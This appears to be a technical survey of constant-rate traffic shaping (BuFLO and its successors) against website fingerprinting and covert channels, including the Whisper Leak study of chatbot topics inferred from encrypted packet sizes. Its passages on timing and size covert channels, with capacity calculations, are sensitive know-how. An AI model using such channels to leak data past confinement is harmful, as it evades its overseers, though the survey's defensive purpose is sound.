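# Constant-rate traffic shaping against network timing and packet-size leaks, from BuFLO to AI data centres

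## What can an observer learn from encrypted traffic?

Constant-rate traffic shaping hides the pattern of communication on a computer network. A shaper, which may be a program or a separate device, holds back outgoing data and releases it in packets of one fixed size at one fixed interval. If no data is waiting when a packet is due, the shaper sends a dummy packet, which contains nothing useful but looks real to anyone without the encryption keys. The traffic therefore looks the same whether the sender is busy or idle. Research on the method mostly starts from BuFLO, a 2012 defence for web browsing, and the method is now also a candidate for protecting machines that train or run AI models.

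### What encryption covers

Networks carry data in packets, blocks of at most about 1,500 bytes on most links. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses and other information that machines along the route need, and a payload, which holds a piece of the content. Encryption scrambles the payload so that only someone with the right key can read it. Websites with "https" addresses use Transport Layer Security (TLS) to do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published the current specification, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, in July 2026.

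A network observer is anyone who can watch the packets on a link but cannot decrypt them, such as an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. The observer can still see each packet's size, timing and direction, count the packets and add up the bytes.

Size survives encryption for a simple reason. The ciphers in modern TLS turn a message into a scrambled message of the same length plus a small constant:

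size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

An observer who knows C can subtract it. This can matter a lot for chatbots, because a language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. The packet lengths then reveal the token lengths. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that if a service puts several tokens into a packet, the observer gets only their combined length and has to estimate how many there were.

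*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured how well an observer can identify the topic of a conversation from such traces. McDonald and Bar Or had a language model generate 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, then put each one 100 times to 28 language models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted records and the time between them, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back 20 of the phrasings for testing. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a classifier that finds every target with no false alarms, was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Sizes alone were usually enough. Timing alone also worked, but less well. For one small GPT-4.1 model on Microsoft's service, sizes gave 91.0% and timing 84.0%. Conversations with Amazon's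 Nova models were the hardest to identify, with scores of 71 to 78%, perhaps because the service sends tokens in larger batches.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting with 10,000 innocent conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, they expect an observer to catch 5 to 20% of the targets with no false alarms. This projection deserves less weight than their other results because it rests on a sample of 11,716 innocent questions. Finding no false alarms in a sample of that size cannot rule out a true rate of one in 11,716, or nearly one per 10,000. At that rate, the observer would get at least four false alarms for every conversation correctly caught. This uncertainty does not change the basic result that the topic of an encrypted conversation leaks through the shape of the traffic.

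### Leaks by accident and leaks by design

The chatbot companies leaked their users' topics through a side channel, which is a leak that the sender does not intend. A covert channel is one that the sender creates on purpose, using a feature not designed for communication.

The second idea, confinement, is the older one in computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner without the customer noticing. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot pass any information to anyone except the customer.

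Some of the escape routes Lampson listed are crude, such as writing a file into the directory of the program's owner. Others are less obvious. The program can encode data in the bill it issues for its services. It can open and close a file in an agreed rhythm, so that a second program can read one bit at a time by trying to open the same file. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a second program on the same machine can detect the changes in the system's speed. This last route is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the effect on the system is not zero.

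He used the word "covert" only for routes like the last, which nobody intended for information transfer. The US Department of Defense later adopted a wider definition: any channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the US government's handbook on the subject, uses the wider definition, as does most later writing.

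Gligor divides covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, the sender writes a value and the receiver reads it. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the time. Gligor sees no fundamental distinction between them in theory and keeps the two terms only for consistency with the government's criteria, but they are still useful for networks. *Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) classifies channels by what the receiver gets. In a timing channel, the response is always the same and only its arrival time varies. In a storage channel, the responses differ but all take equally long. If both vary, the channel is called mixed.

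Packet size is a storage channel. A program can encode a number in how many bytes it sends, and anyone on the link can read that number without decrypting anything. If the program can pick any length from 1 to 1,024 bytes, each packet conveys ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At 100 packets a second, this makes 1,000 bits per second, even if the program doesn't vary the timing. Ordinary encrypted traffic varies in both size and timing, so it offers a mixed channel, and a defence that holds only one of them constant leaves the other open.

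There is little documentation of whether anyone uses covert channels outside the laboratory. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the question went unanswered for years because of its sensitivity, until the cryptographer Bob Morris answered only "Yes" at a workshop. Millen gives no specific case.

### Who is sending, and who is listening

A defence that solves the problem in one situation can be nearly useless in another, depending on what the sender wants and who receives the leak. Three situations therefore need separate treatment.

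An honest sender, such as a chatbot user or someone reading a web page, wants to leak nothing. An outside observer has no code agreed with the sender and must infer the sender's activity from traffic statistics, as McDonald and Bar Or did. The sender will cooperate fully with any defence.

A malicious program inside a protected machine can pass secrets through encrypted traffic to an accomplice who watches the link but holds no keys. *Covert Channels over Network Traffic* (Prendergast, 2017), a technical note from Australia's defence research agency, demonstrates this with two virtual Android devices that exchanged messages across an untrusted network. A trusted encryptor on each device made the contents unreadable in transit. A malicious app on the sending device delayed its packets slightly, so that each gap between them fell into one of three bands, standing for 0, 1 and end of message.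 The accomplice in the network recovered a latitude and longitude from the gaps alone. Such a program can also send data through header fields that stay readable, unless a gateway rewrites them.

**A malicious program's accomplice may be the recipient**, who holds the decryption keys. Prendergast treats a receiver who can see the content as the worst case, and gives the example of a low-security system that is allowed to receive some messages from a high-security one. A defender cannot hide the real traffic among dummy packets, because the recipient can tell which packets are false. The program also doesn't need to encode the stolen data in packet timing. It can put the data in the payload, where encryption protects it from everyone except the accomplice.

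In both malicious cases, the two parties can agree on a code beforehand. Because the receiver then knows exactly what to look for, a pattern too faint to reveal anything about an honest user may still be enough to send a message.

### Measuring a channel

The usual measure of a channel's danger is its capacity, the highest rate, in bits per second, at which information can pass through it without error. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Estimates normally assume that nothing disturbs the sender and receiver. Noise on a real link would slow them down, but Prendergast warns against relying on it, because the accomplice may sit between the legitimate endpoints and can make the link look noisier than it is.

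A program can send bits by varying the gap between packets, for example by leaving 10 milliseconds (ms) for 0 and 20 ms for 1. If it uses the two gaps equally often, each gap conveys one bit and lasts 15 ms on average, so the rate is 1/15 bit per ms, or 66.7 bits per second.

It can do slightly better, because short gaps are cheap and it pays to use more of them. To find the limit, count how many different sequences of gaps fill a stretch of exactly t milliseconds, and call the number N(t). Each sequence begins either with a short gap, which leaves t − 10 ms to fill, or with a long one, which leaves t − 20. So

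N(t) = N(t − 10) + N(t − 20)

For 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 ms this gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 sequences, the Fibonacci numbers. For one second it gives about 5.7 × 10²⁰, or roughly 2⁶⁹, so one second of gaps can carry about 69 bits.

The exact figure follows from the rate of growth. Over long stretches N(t) grows in proportion to 2^(Ct), where C is the capacity in bits per millisecond. Put that into the equation and divide both sides by 2^(Ct):

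1 = 2^(−10C) + 2^(−20C)

With x = 2^(−10C), this becomes x + x² = 1. The positive solution is x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, so C = −log₂(0.618)/10 ≈ 0.0694 bits per ms, or 69.4 bits per second. Moskowitz and Miller solve the general case, in which one symbol takes q clock ticks and the other takes 2q. Jonathan Millen had earlier discussed the case where the symbols take one and two ticks, as they note in a previous paper.

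The solution also gives the best mix of gaps, where x (about 62%) is the share of short gaps and x² (about 38%) is the share of long ones. Each gap then carries slightly less than one bit (0.96), but the average gap falls from 15 ms to 13.8 ms, so the channel carries more bits per second.

The best mix raises the rate by only 4%. Having more gap lengths to choose from raises it far more. If the accomplice's clock is precise enough to distinguish gaps that differ by one millisecond, the program can use all eleven lengths from 10 to 20 ms. Using them equally often gives log₂(11)/15 bits per ms, or about 231 bits per second, and the best mix gives about 244.

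### How much is too much

Whether a leak of 70 bits per second is tolerable depends on the secret, though the rate is tiny for a modern network. Gligor considers a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second needs some 200 seconds to leak one image, so it leaks at most 18 an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considers that threat negligible. His second example is a 64-bit encryption key used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bit per second leaks the key in under 11 minutes, and the two-gap channel described above would leak it in less than a second. For this case Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key is out of date before all of it has leaked.

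Gligor describes three ways of handling a known channel. The first is to eliminate it by changing the system, for instance by giving each party its own share of a resource instead of letting them compete for it. The second is to limit it by adding delay or noise until its capacity falls to an acceptable level; the rate that remains is the residual capacity. The third is to audit it by recording its use, so that anyone who exploits it risks discovery.

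Under the Defense Department's guidelines, designers should try to eliminate any covert channel above 0.1 bit per second, reduce those they cannot eliminate to 1 bit per second or less, audit any that remain above 0.1, and ignore the rest. The department considered a channel of 100 bits per second unacceptable in a secure system because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed. Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1, and that the right limits depend on the application.

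Auditing is the weakest of the three countermeasures against timing channels. Legitimate programs often perform the same actions that carry a hidden message, and a careful leaker encrypts the data first, so even a complete log does not reveal what data was leaked. Gligor calls auditing impractical for some timing channels.

### A schedule with nothing to choose

A program can use a covert channel only if it can do at least two things that an accomplice can tell apart. Constant-rate shaping works by removing those alternatives.

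Suppose first that a gateway releases packets only on the ticks of a 10 ms clock, and holds any that arrive between ticks. Prendergast estimates that without this measure, a program sending 100 packets a second, with gaps readable to the millisecond, could pass about 332 bits per second. The clock lowers the limit to 100 bits per second. It removes the fine differences in timing, but the accomplice can still see whether a packet leaves at each tick, which gives one bit every 10 ms.

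If the gateway fills each empty tick with a dummy packet, every tick looks the same to an observer without the keys. Only one sequence is then possible for any stretch of time, so N(t) = 1, its logarithm is zero, and the timing capacity is zero. Packet size also conveys no information if every packet is 1,000 bytes long, because the sender has only one length to choose from and log₂(1) = 0 bits. The number of packets and the total volume then depend only on how long the clock has been running. If each direction has its own schedule, the direction of the packets reveals nothing either.

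Lampson described the principle in 1973. His rule of "masking" requires the caller, not the confined program, to determine everything that goes into a covert channel. To enforce it, he suggested slowing the program down or generating spurious disk references. Modern shapers similarly delay packets and send dummy ones. Lampson expected enforcement to involve high overhead, so he offered a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit the channel's capacity.

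Random noise slows a program's leak, whereas a perfectly fixed sending schedule leaves no signal to recover. Prendergast had a gateway inject dummy packets at random moments into the stream from the malicious app. Errors in the hidden message rose steeply, because each extra packet added a false symbol and pushed all the later ones out of place. But an accomplice can ask for repeats or use an error-correcting code, and Prendergast expected either to weaken the effect.

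The figure of zero leakage assumes that packets leave exactly on schedule, that nothing the program does can start, stop or change the schedule, and that the observer cannot tell a dummy packet from a real one. Whether the first two conditions hold depends on the engineering. The third fails when the program's accomplice is the recipient, who can decrypt each packet, discard the dummies and read whatever the program wrote in the rest.

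## How does BuFLO work, and what did its first test show?

A fixed schedule hides everything only while it runs. On the web, a person loads a page in a few seconds and then reads it for a minute, and few people would want to keep sending dummy packets the whole time. But if the shaper stops as soon as the page has loaded, the stopping time depends on the page and so leaks information about it. BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscation, pronounced "buffalo") runs the schedule for a set minimum time, so all pages that finish loading within that time look alike.

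Dyer, Coull and colleagues introduced BuFLO in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012) after testing nine lower-overhead defences against website fingerprinting and finding that none worked. Website fingerprinting identifies the page a user loads from the pattern of the encrypted traffic.

### The test

The user in this test reaches the web through an encrypted tunnel to a proxy, a machine that fetches pages for the user. The encryption hides even the website's address, so an observer between the user and the proxy can only compare the packets' sizes, times and directions with recordings of known pages.

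Dyer and colleagues took their recordings from two earlier projects. For *Inferring the Source of Encrypted HTTP Connections* (2006), Liberatore and Levine loaded their university department's 2,000 most popular sites every six hours for two months. Herrmann, Wendolsky and Federrath recorded 775 pages in 2009. The older recordings were noisier. In that set, 13.8% of page loads contained ten packets or fewer, probably because the page had failed to load properly, compared with 0.4% in the newer set. Dyer and colleagues found the same broad pattern in both sets but based most of their analysis on the newer one. Their figures below come from that set unless stated otherwise.

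For each trial, they picked k pages at random and told the attacker that the user would load one of them, a setup known as a closed world. They took 20 consecutive recordings of each page, using 16 to train a classifier and 4 to test it. They applied the defence to all 20, so the attacker trained on defended traffic. With k = 128, they ran 256 trials, which gave 131,072 test loads. Random guessing would be right once in 128 times, or 0.8%.

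This set-up favours the attacker. Real users keep several tabs open, have parts of pages cached in their browser, and visit pages the attacker has never recorded. Dyer and colleagues accept that their attacks might do worse in practice, but argue that a general-purpose defence should also work when conditions favour the attacker.

### Nine ways to hide packet lengths

Seven of the nine defences only pad packets, adding meaningless bytes before encryption. Some add a random amount, and others round each length up to a multiple of 128 bytes, a power of two, or the 1,500-byte maximum.

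Padding every packet to the maximum size had a good reputation as a defence. Liberatore and Levine had tested it on 1,000 sites and found that it cut the accuracy of the classifier that did best on padded traffic from 68.0% to 7.7%, but it also made the traffic 2.45 times as large. They advised designers of privacy systems to pad packets to one of a small number of sizes.

The two remaining defences make one page's traffic imitate another's. *Traffic Morphing* (Wright, Coull and Monrose, 2009) proposed both as alternatives to full padding that use less bandwidth. In direct target sampling, the sender draws a new length for each packet at random from the lengths that the imitated page uses. The sender pads the packet if the new length is longer, or splits it and draws again for the rest if the new length is shorter.

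Traffic morphing does the same at the lowest possible cost. Let X be the list of probabilities with which the real page uses each packet length, and Y the same list for the page it imitates. The sender needs a table of probabilities A such that

Y = AX

Each column of A gives the probabilities of changing one original length to each possible new length. With n lengths, A has n² entries but only 2n equations to satisfy, so there are usually many solutions. The sender precomputes the solution that minimises the expected change in size.

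Suppose 80% of a page's packets are 100 bytes long and 20% are 1,500 bytes long, and the page it should imitate uses the two lengths equally often. The table that adds the fewest bytes leaves the long packets unchanged and pads 37.5% of the short ones to 1,500 bytes. This makes the shares equal, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and adds an average of 0.8 × 0.375 × 1,400 = 420 bytes per packet. Padding every short packet to 1,500 bytes would add an average of 1,120.

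Wright and colleagues tested morphing against a classifier that used packet sizes to tell two web pages apart. Morphing reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.4% to 4.5% and increased the data sent by 38.9%. Accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from random guessing because the classifier, which had not been trained on morphed traffic, kept mistaking one page for the other. When they trained it on morphed traffic as well, it did 26.8% better than guessing.

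### What padding left visible

Morphing disguises the mix of packet lengths, but a page that sends 200 packets will still send roughly 200 when it imitates a page that sends 2,000. Dyer and colleagues could therefore tell two morphed websites apart 98% of the time with a classifier that used only the total number of bytes in each direction. Scott Coull co-wrote both their paper and the earlier one that introduced morphing.

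They also built VNG++, a classifier that uses three coarse features and ignores individual packet lengths. The features are the total time, the total bytes in each direction, and the size of each burst. A burst is a run of packets in one direction between two packets in the other. If the user sends 100 bytes, receives packets of 1,500 and 100 bytes, then sends packets of 200 and 300 bytes, the bursts are 100, 1,600 and 500 bytes. A burst often corresponds to a single request or a single object on the page, such as an image.

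They compared VNG++ with the strongest existing attack, published by Panchenko and colleagues in 2011. The Panchenko classifier uses many more features, including packet lengths and their order, and a more complicated learning method. The table gives the accuracy of both on 128 pages, as well as that of the classifier that used only total bytes.

| Defence | What the sender does | Extra bytes | Panchenko | VNG++ | Total bytes only |
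|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Encrypts only | 0% | 97.2% | 93.9% | 80.1% |
| Session random | Adds one random amount, up to 248 bytes, to every packet of a page load | 7.1% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 54.9% |
| Packet random | Draws a new amount, up to 248 bytes, for each packet | 7.1% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 77.4% |
| Linear | Rounds lengths up to a multiple of 128 bytes | 3.4% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Exponential | Rounds lengths up to a power of two | 10.3% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 77.1% |
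| Mice-elephants | Pads short packets to 128 bytes, all others to the maximum | 39.3% | 94.5% | 91.7% | 72.3% |
| Pad to maximum | Pads every packet to 1,500 bytes | 58.1% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 62.7% |
| Random to maximum | Adds a random amount, up to the 1,500-byte limit | 28.8% | 92.1% | 87.6% | 64.6% |
| Direct target sampling | Redraws lengths from those of another page | 66.5% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 41.2% |
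| Traffic morphing | Imitates another page's lengths at the lowest cost | 49.8% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 43.0% |

No defence brought the accuracy of either of the two strong classifiers below 80%. Even with 775 pages to choose from, both stayed above 60%. VNG++ did about as well as the Panchenko classifier against defended traffic, so the detailed features contributed little once padding had obscured them.

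The defences failed because they barely changed the totals. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes makes the packets identical in size, but the observer can still count them. Liberatore and Levine's classifier uses the number of packets of each length, so padding left it with only two numbers, one packet count for each direction. It still identified 63.1% of the page loads, far more than the 7.7% they had reported. This was partly because the new test was easier, with 128 candidates instead of 1,000 and four times as many training examples. On their own noisier recordings, it identified 41.3%.

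More padding did not reliably give more protection. Padding all packets of a page load by the same random amount added 7.1% overhead and worked about as well as padding them to the maximum size, which added 58.1%. It also worked better than choosing a new random amount for each packet. Random changes to individual packets average out over a page load, whereas a single shift applied to all of them produces lengths that are unlikely to have appeared in the classifier's training data.

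Dyer and colleagues concluded that a defence has to hide total time, total bytes and bursts, and that doing so adds substantial overhead. To make pages equal in total bytes without cutting any off, the sender has to pad the smaller ones to match the largest. To smooth out bursts, it has to hold data back, which adds delay.

### The algorithm

BuFLO has three settings:

- **d** is the size of every packet, in bytes.
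- **ρ** (rho) is the interval between packets, in milliseconds.
- **τ** (tau) is the minimum time for which the schedule runs, also in milliseconds.

When a page load starts, the shaper at each end of the tunnel works as follows:

1. It puts all outgoing data into a buffer as the data arrives.
2. Every ρ milliseconds, it takes up to d bytes from the buffer and sends them as one packet. If there are fewer than d bytes, it pads them to d. If the buffer is empty, it sends a dummy packet of d bytes.
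3. It stops once the page load has ended, the buffer is empty and at least τ milliseconds have passed. Until then, it repeats step 2.

The shaper cannot tell when a page load begins or ends, so the design assumes that the application sends a signal. Dyer and colleagues considered making τ a maximum instead, with the shaper closing the connection when time ran out. They rejected this as impractical because, although all pages would take equally long, any page that needed more time would never finish loading.

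Take d = 1,000 bytes, ρ = 20 ms and τ = 10 seconds. The shaper sends 50 packets a second, so it sends at least 500 packets, or 500 kilobytes (kB), in each direction. Suppose three pages of different sizes arrive at the proxy faster than the shaper can pass them on to the user:

| Page size | Packets with real data | Dummy packets | Total packets | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kB | 60 | 440 | 500 | 10 s |
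| 400 kB | 400 | 100 | 500 | 10 s |
| 800 kB | 800 | 0 | 800 | 16 s |

The observer cannot tell the 60 kB page from the 400 kB page, because both produce 500 identical packets at identical times. Padding adds the most overhead to the 60 kB page, for which the proxy sends more than eight times as much data as the page contains. The 800 kB page takes 16 seconds, so the observer can tell it from the other two. The observer can also work out its size to within 1,000 bytes, because only a page of more than 799,000 and at most 800,000 bytes needs exactly 800 packets. This rules out every page in the set with a different packet count.

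### The results

Dyer and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings, again with 128 pages. Five of them show the pattern:

| τ | ρ | d | Extra bytes | Added delay | Panchenko | VNG++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 ms | 1,000 bytes | 93.5% | 6.0 s | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| 0 | 20 ms | 1,500 bytes | 201.3% | 1.2 s | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| 10 s | 40 ms | 1,000 bytes | 129.2% | 6.0 s | 14.1% | 12.5% |
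| 10 s | 20 ms | 1,000 bytes | 364.5% | 2.4 s | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| 10 s | 20 ms | 1,500 bytes | 418.8% | 1.2 s | 5.1% | 4.1% |

An overhead of 418.8% means the defended traffic is 5.188 times as large as the original. *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) restates the figure this way.

Even the lightest setting protected users far better than any of the nine other defences, but the attacker still identified more than a quarter of the page loads. The heaviest setting cut this to about one in twenty, still more than six times the success rate of random guessing.

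Adding a minimum duration to the lightest setting reduced accuracy more, and with less extra data, than using a heavier schedule. With τ = 0, a faster schedule and larger packets more than doubled the extra data, but accuracy fell only from 27.3% to 24.1%. Adding a ten-second minimum to the slow schedule added much less data and roughly halved accuracy, to 14.1%.

With a minimum duration set, the sending rate determines how many pages can finish loading within it. At 1,000 bytes every 40 ms, the shaper can send 250 kB in ten seconds. The median page load in these recordings was about 236 kB, so a large share of the pages must have taken longer than ten seconds. At 1,500 bytes every 20 ms, the shaper can send 750 kB in the same time.

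The 5.1% average probably hides large differences between pages. If five or six of the 128 pages always overran by a recognisable amount and the rest were indistinguishable, the attacker would identify those few every time and could only guess at the others, averaging about 5% accuracy. Real page loads vary more than this, but a defence that looks strong on average may give no protection to a user whose favourite page is large. For this reason, Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson define a stricter standard, under which even the most recognisable page must be hard to identify. They note that all earlier papers on the subject had reported averages.

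### When BuFLO leaks

Dyer and colleagues name two conditions under which the running time depends on the page:

- **The page is still producing data when τ runs out.** A slow server might take 12 seconds to deliver a 100 kB page. With the settings of the example, the shaper sends 600 packets instead of 500, although the page is small.
- **The page has finished, but some of its data is still in the buffer.** If the 800 kB page reaches the proxy in five seconds, the shaper has passed on only 500 kB when τ runs out, and needs another six seconds for the rest.

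A longer minimum helps in both cases, but a faster schedule helps only with the backlog, since it cannot make a slow server respond sooner. Either change adds dummy packets to every small page.

With no minimum duration, BuFLO can even help the attacker. Dyer and colleagues report that the lightest setting raised the accuracy of a classifier that used only the total time from 9.9% to 27.3%. They explain that slowing pages down amplifies the differences in their loading times. On an ordinary connection, total time is a poor fingerprint because it also depends on the server and the network. Total size is a very good one, and a classifier that used only the number of bytes was 80.1% accurate on undefended traffic. At 1,000 bytes every 40 ms, a 300 kB page takes at least 12 seconds to send and a 400 kB page at least 16, so an attacker can estimate a page's size from its loading time.

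The 27.3% figure may be a mistake, however. Dyer and colleagues' table of BuFLO results doesn't include the time-only classifier, and the Panchenko classifier scored exactly 27.3% at the same setting. Their explanation holds either way, because under BuFLO the number of packets and the number of bytes are both fixed multiples of the running time, so the Panchenko classifier also had little other information to use.

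### A strawman, tested under ideal conditions

Dyer and colleagues called BuFLO an "inefficient strawman" and did not propose that anyone use it. Earlier researchers had often suggested sending fixed-size packets at fixed intervals as a foolproof defence, without working out the details. After nine other defences had failed, Dyer and colleagues wanted to know whether any defence that works on packets could succeed, even with prohibitive overhead. They described their results as mostly negative, because BuFLO was extremely wasteful and soon leaked information when they made modest attempts to reduce the waste.

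Dyer and colleagues used the existing recordings to calculate what the traffic would have looked like if a shaper had sent it, without running BuFLO on a network. They assumed that packets leave exactly on time, which is hard on a real computer and impossible for some values of ρ. They also assumed that the shaper always detects when a page load begins and ends, and they ignored interactions between the layers of networking software on a machine. They chose these ideal conditions deliberately, reasoning that a defence that failed under them would be unlikely to work elsewhere.

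This reasoning is sound for a negative result, but it means the 5.1% shows only what a perfect implementation might achieve. Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson built and ran a modified version called CS-BuFLO. They list several problems that do not arise in a simulation, including lost packets, retransmissions and dependencies between events. For example, a browser can request an image only after it has received the part of the page that mentions the image. If the shaper delays that part, the request and everything that follows it also come later.

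### Later tests of BuFLO

Later researchers judged BuFLO more harshly, partly because they assumed a stronger attacker. *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) calculated the success of an ideal attacker, who can tell two pages apart unless they produce exactly the same traffic. On 800 websites, this attacker could identify 41.5% of page loads at an overhead of 199%. Dyer and colleagues had measured 9.4% at almost the same overhead (197.5%), even though they used far fewer pages, which should have made identification easier. The two studies used different pages, but much of the gap probably comes from the attacker, since a real classifier has to learn from a few noisy examples.

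Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, reached a similar figure by a different method. He used recordings of 100 pages, each loaded 90 times over Tor, a network that hides users' identities by passing their traffic through several relays. He then estimated the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with a given set of features. The estimate starts from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each page load the label of the most similar one in its training data. With L equally likely pages and unlimited training data, the error of this classifier, R(NN), and the lowest possible error, R*, satisfy

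R* ≤ R(NN) ≤ R* × (2 − R* × L/(L − 1))

A measured value of R(NN) therefore gives a lower limit for R*. For BuFLO, that limit was 56.9%, so an attacker might succeed up to 43% of the time. The formula implies that the nearest-neighbour classifier itself was right only about 19% of the time. The attacks in the study may all have fallen well short of 43%.

Cherubin also compared the features that attackers had used between 2006 and 2016. Against BuFLO, the lowest possible error was 60.6% with the oldest set and 56.9% with the newest. Ten years of better features reduced this error by less than four percentage points because a fixed schedule leaves so little to measure.

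Defences with less overhead than BuFLO have protected less well against later attacks. In *Lightening the Load*, Khajavi and Wang (2025) write that BuFLO gives strong protection with high overhead, but has no proven limit on an attacker's success. They also collected the best published attacks on later defences. Against two that add dummy packets at random instead of fixing the rate, deep-learning attacks reached 96.6% and 95.9%. The lowest figure in their comparison was 25.3%, against Tamaraw, a constant-rate successor to BuFLO.

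## How did later designs improve on BuFLO?

BuFLO uses one schedule for every page and every connection. This wastes bandwidth on slow sites, delays fast ones and protects small pages better than large ones. Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson point out in *CS-BuFLO* that BuFLO also keeps sending at the same rate when the network is congested, which leaves less capacity for other users. Their design adjusts its rate to the website's. Tamaraw keeps the rate fixed but stops only when the number of packets sent reaches certain totals, and RegulaTor replaces the constant rate with one that rises and falls as web traffic usually does.

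### CS-BuFLO: adjusting the rate

CS-BuFLO stands for Congestion-Sensitive BuFLO. It sends packets of 600 bytes and chooses the average interval between them as follows:

1. The shaper records the gaps between consecutive packets that carry real data. It ignores a gap if a packet went the other way in the meantime, because the site may simply have been waiting for a request.
2. Whenever the amount of data sent passes a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256 kB, the shaper takes the median of the recorded gaps.
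3. It rounds the median down to a power of two and uses the result as the new average interval.

Gaps of 9, 11, 12, 13 and 40 ms have a median of 12 ms, so the new interval is 8 ms. The 40 ms gap has no effect, and any median from 8 ms to just under 16 ms would give the same interval. The intervals are deliberately coarse because an observer can learn something about the site from every change of rate. Changes are also rare because each threshold is twice the last, so a one-megabyte page passes only about 20 of them.

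The shaper varies each gap between packets at random, from zero to twice the average. Earlier research had found that a busy processor slightly disturbs a supposedly fixed schedule, and random gaps make these disturbances harder to detect.

To cope with congestion, CS-BuFLO sends its packets over TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol), the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, which slows down when the network is busy. The shaper always tries to send TCP the same amount of data, so the amount reveals nothing. If TCP's queue is full, the shaper takes back the dummy data and keeps the real data for the next attempt. The prototype lacked this last feature, and the tests ran on a fast local network with little congestion, so nobody knows how much it would save.

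CS-BuFLO also rounds up the amount of traffic it sends before stopping. Suppose by the end of a page load, the shaper has sent 200 kB of real data and 350 kB of dummy data (with 1 kB as 1,024 bytes). Under total padding, it continues until the total is a power of two, which is 1,024 kB. Under payload padding, it rounds only the real data up to a power of two, 256 kB, and continues until the total is a multiple of that, 768 kB. Neither rule more than doubles the traffic. With total padding, all page loads that end between 64 kB and 16 MB are padded to one of nine totals.

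Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson built the design into OpenSSH, a program for encrypted connections, and loaded 200 popular sites 20 times each. With total padding at the user's end and payload padding at the proxy, the best of three attacks identified 20.6% of the page loads, compared with 84.4% over an ordinary OpenSSH connection. Pages needed 2.8 times as much data and took 3.3 times as long. Payload padding at both ends reduced the data to 2.3 times the original but raised the share of page loads identified to 34.3%.

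Padding the user's small upload stream helps protect the much larger download. The researchers suggest that if the user's computer falls silent first, the data that arrives afterwards reveals the size of the last item on the page. Padding at the proxy mattered less. In a trial with 50 pages, they let the proxy stop as soon as the user's side had finished and the page was complete. This cut the data sent from 3.4 to 2.6 times the original amount, and the attacker did no better.

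CS-BuFLO did not clearly improve on BuFLO's balance between overhead and protection. With 120 sites, the Panchenko classifier identified 23.4% of page loads under CS-BuFLO at 180% overhead, compared with 24.1% at about 200% in Dyer and colleagues' simulation of BuFLO. But CS-BuFLO achieved this on a real network, without having to be tuned to the user's connection.

### Tamaraw: stopping at round numbers

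Cai and colleagues introduced Tamaraw in the same paper where they tested BuFLO against an ideal attacker. They named it after a lightweight cousin of the buffalo. Tamaraw makes two main changes to BuFLO.

Tamaraw has a separate rate for each direction, because web users download far more than they upload. It sends 750-byte packets, one every 6 ms towards the user and one every 20 ms towards the website. This gives 125 kB per second for downloads and 37.5 kB for uploads. BuFLO's heaviest setting gives 75 kB per second each way, so Tamaraw carries much more useful traffic at nearly the same total rate.

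Tamaraw also has no minimum duration. Instead, the shaper keeps sending packets in each direction until the number sent is a multiple of a setting called L, usually 100. The table shows the effect on the three pages from the earlier BuFLO example, again assuming that the pages reach the proxy faster than the shaper can pass them on.

| Page size | Packets needed | Packets sent | Data sent by Tamaraw | Data sent by BuFLO |
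|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kB | 80 | 100 | 75 kB | 500 kB |
| 400 kB | 534 | 600 | 450 kB | 500 kB |
| 800 kB | 1,067 | 1,100 | 825 kB | 800 kB |

Under Tamaraw, an observer can tell the 60 kB page from the 400 kB page, which BuFLO prevented. But the 800 kB page now looks like every other page between 750 and 825 kB, whereas under BuFLO an observer could tell it from all the others. Tamaraw replaces BuFLO's very large group of small pages, which required heavy overhead, with moderately large groups for pages of every size.

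Cai and colleagues tested this by loading the BBC's home page 400 times and making a second set of recordings that differed in one respect, such as extra packets at the end. They then checked how large the difference had to be before a simple classifier could tell the two sets apart. With 85 extra incoming packets, the classifier reached 75% accuracy under BuFLO, but even 180 were not enough for it to do so under Tamaraw. BuFLO was better at hiding extra outgoing packets, because it sends so many outgoing dummy packets.

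On 100 popular pages, Tamaraw added 123% to the data sent and BuFLO added 149%, but both made pages take more than four times as long to load. As in the first BuFLO test, the simulation provided the shaper with the point at which each page finished. Cai and colleagues suggest that a real shaper could treat a long enough run of dummy packets as the end of a page.

### The best possible attacker

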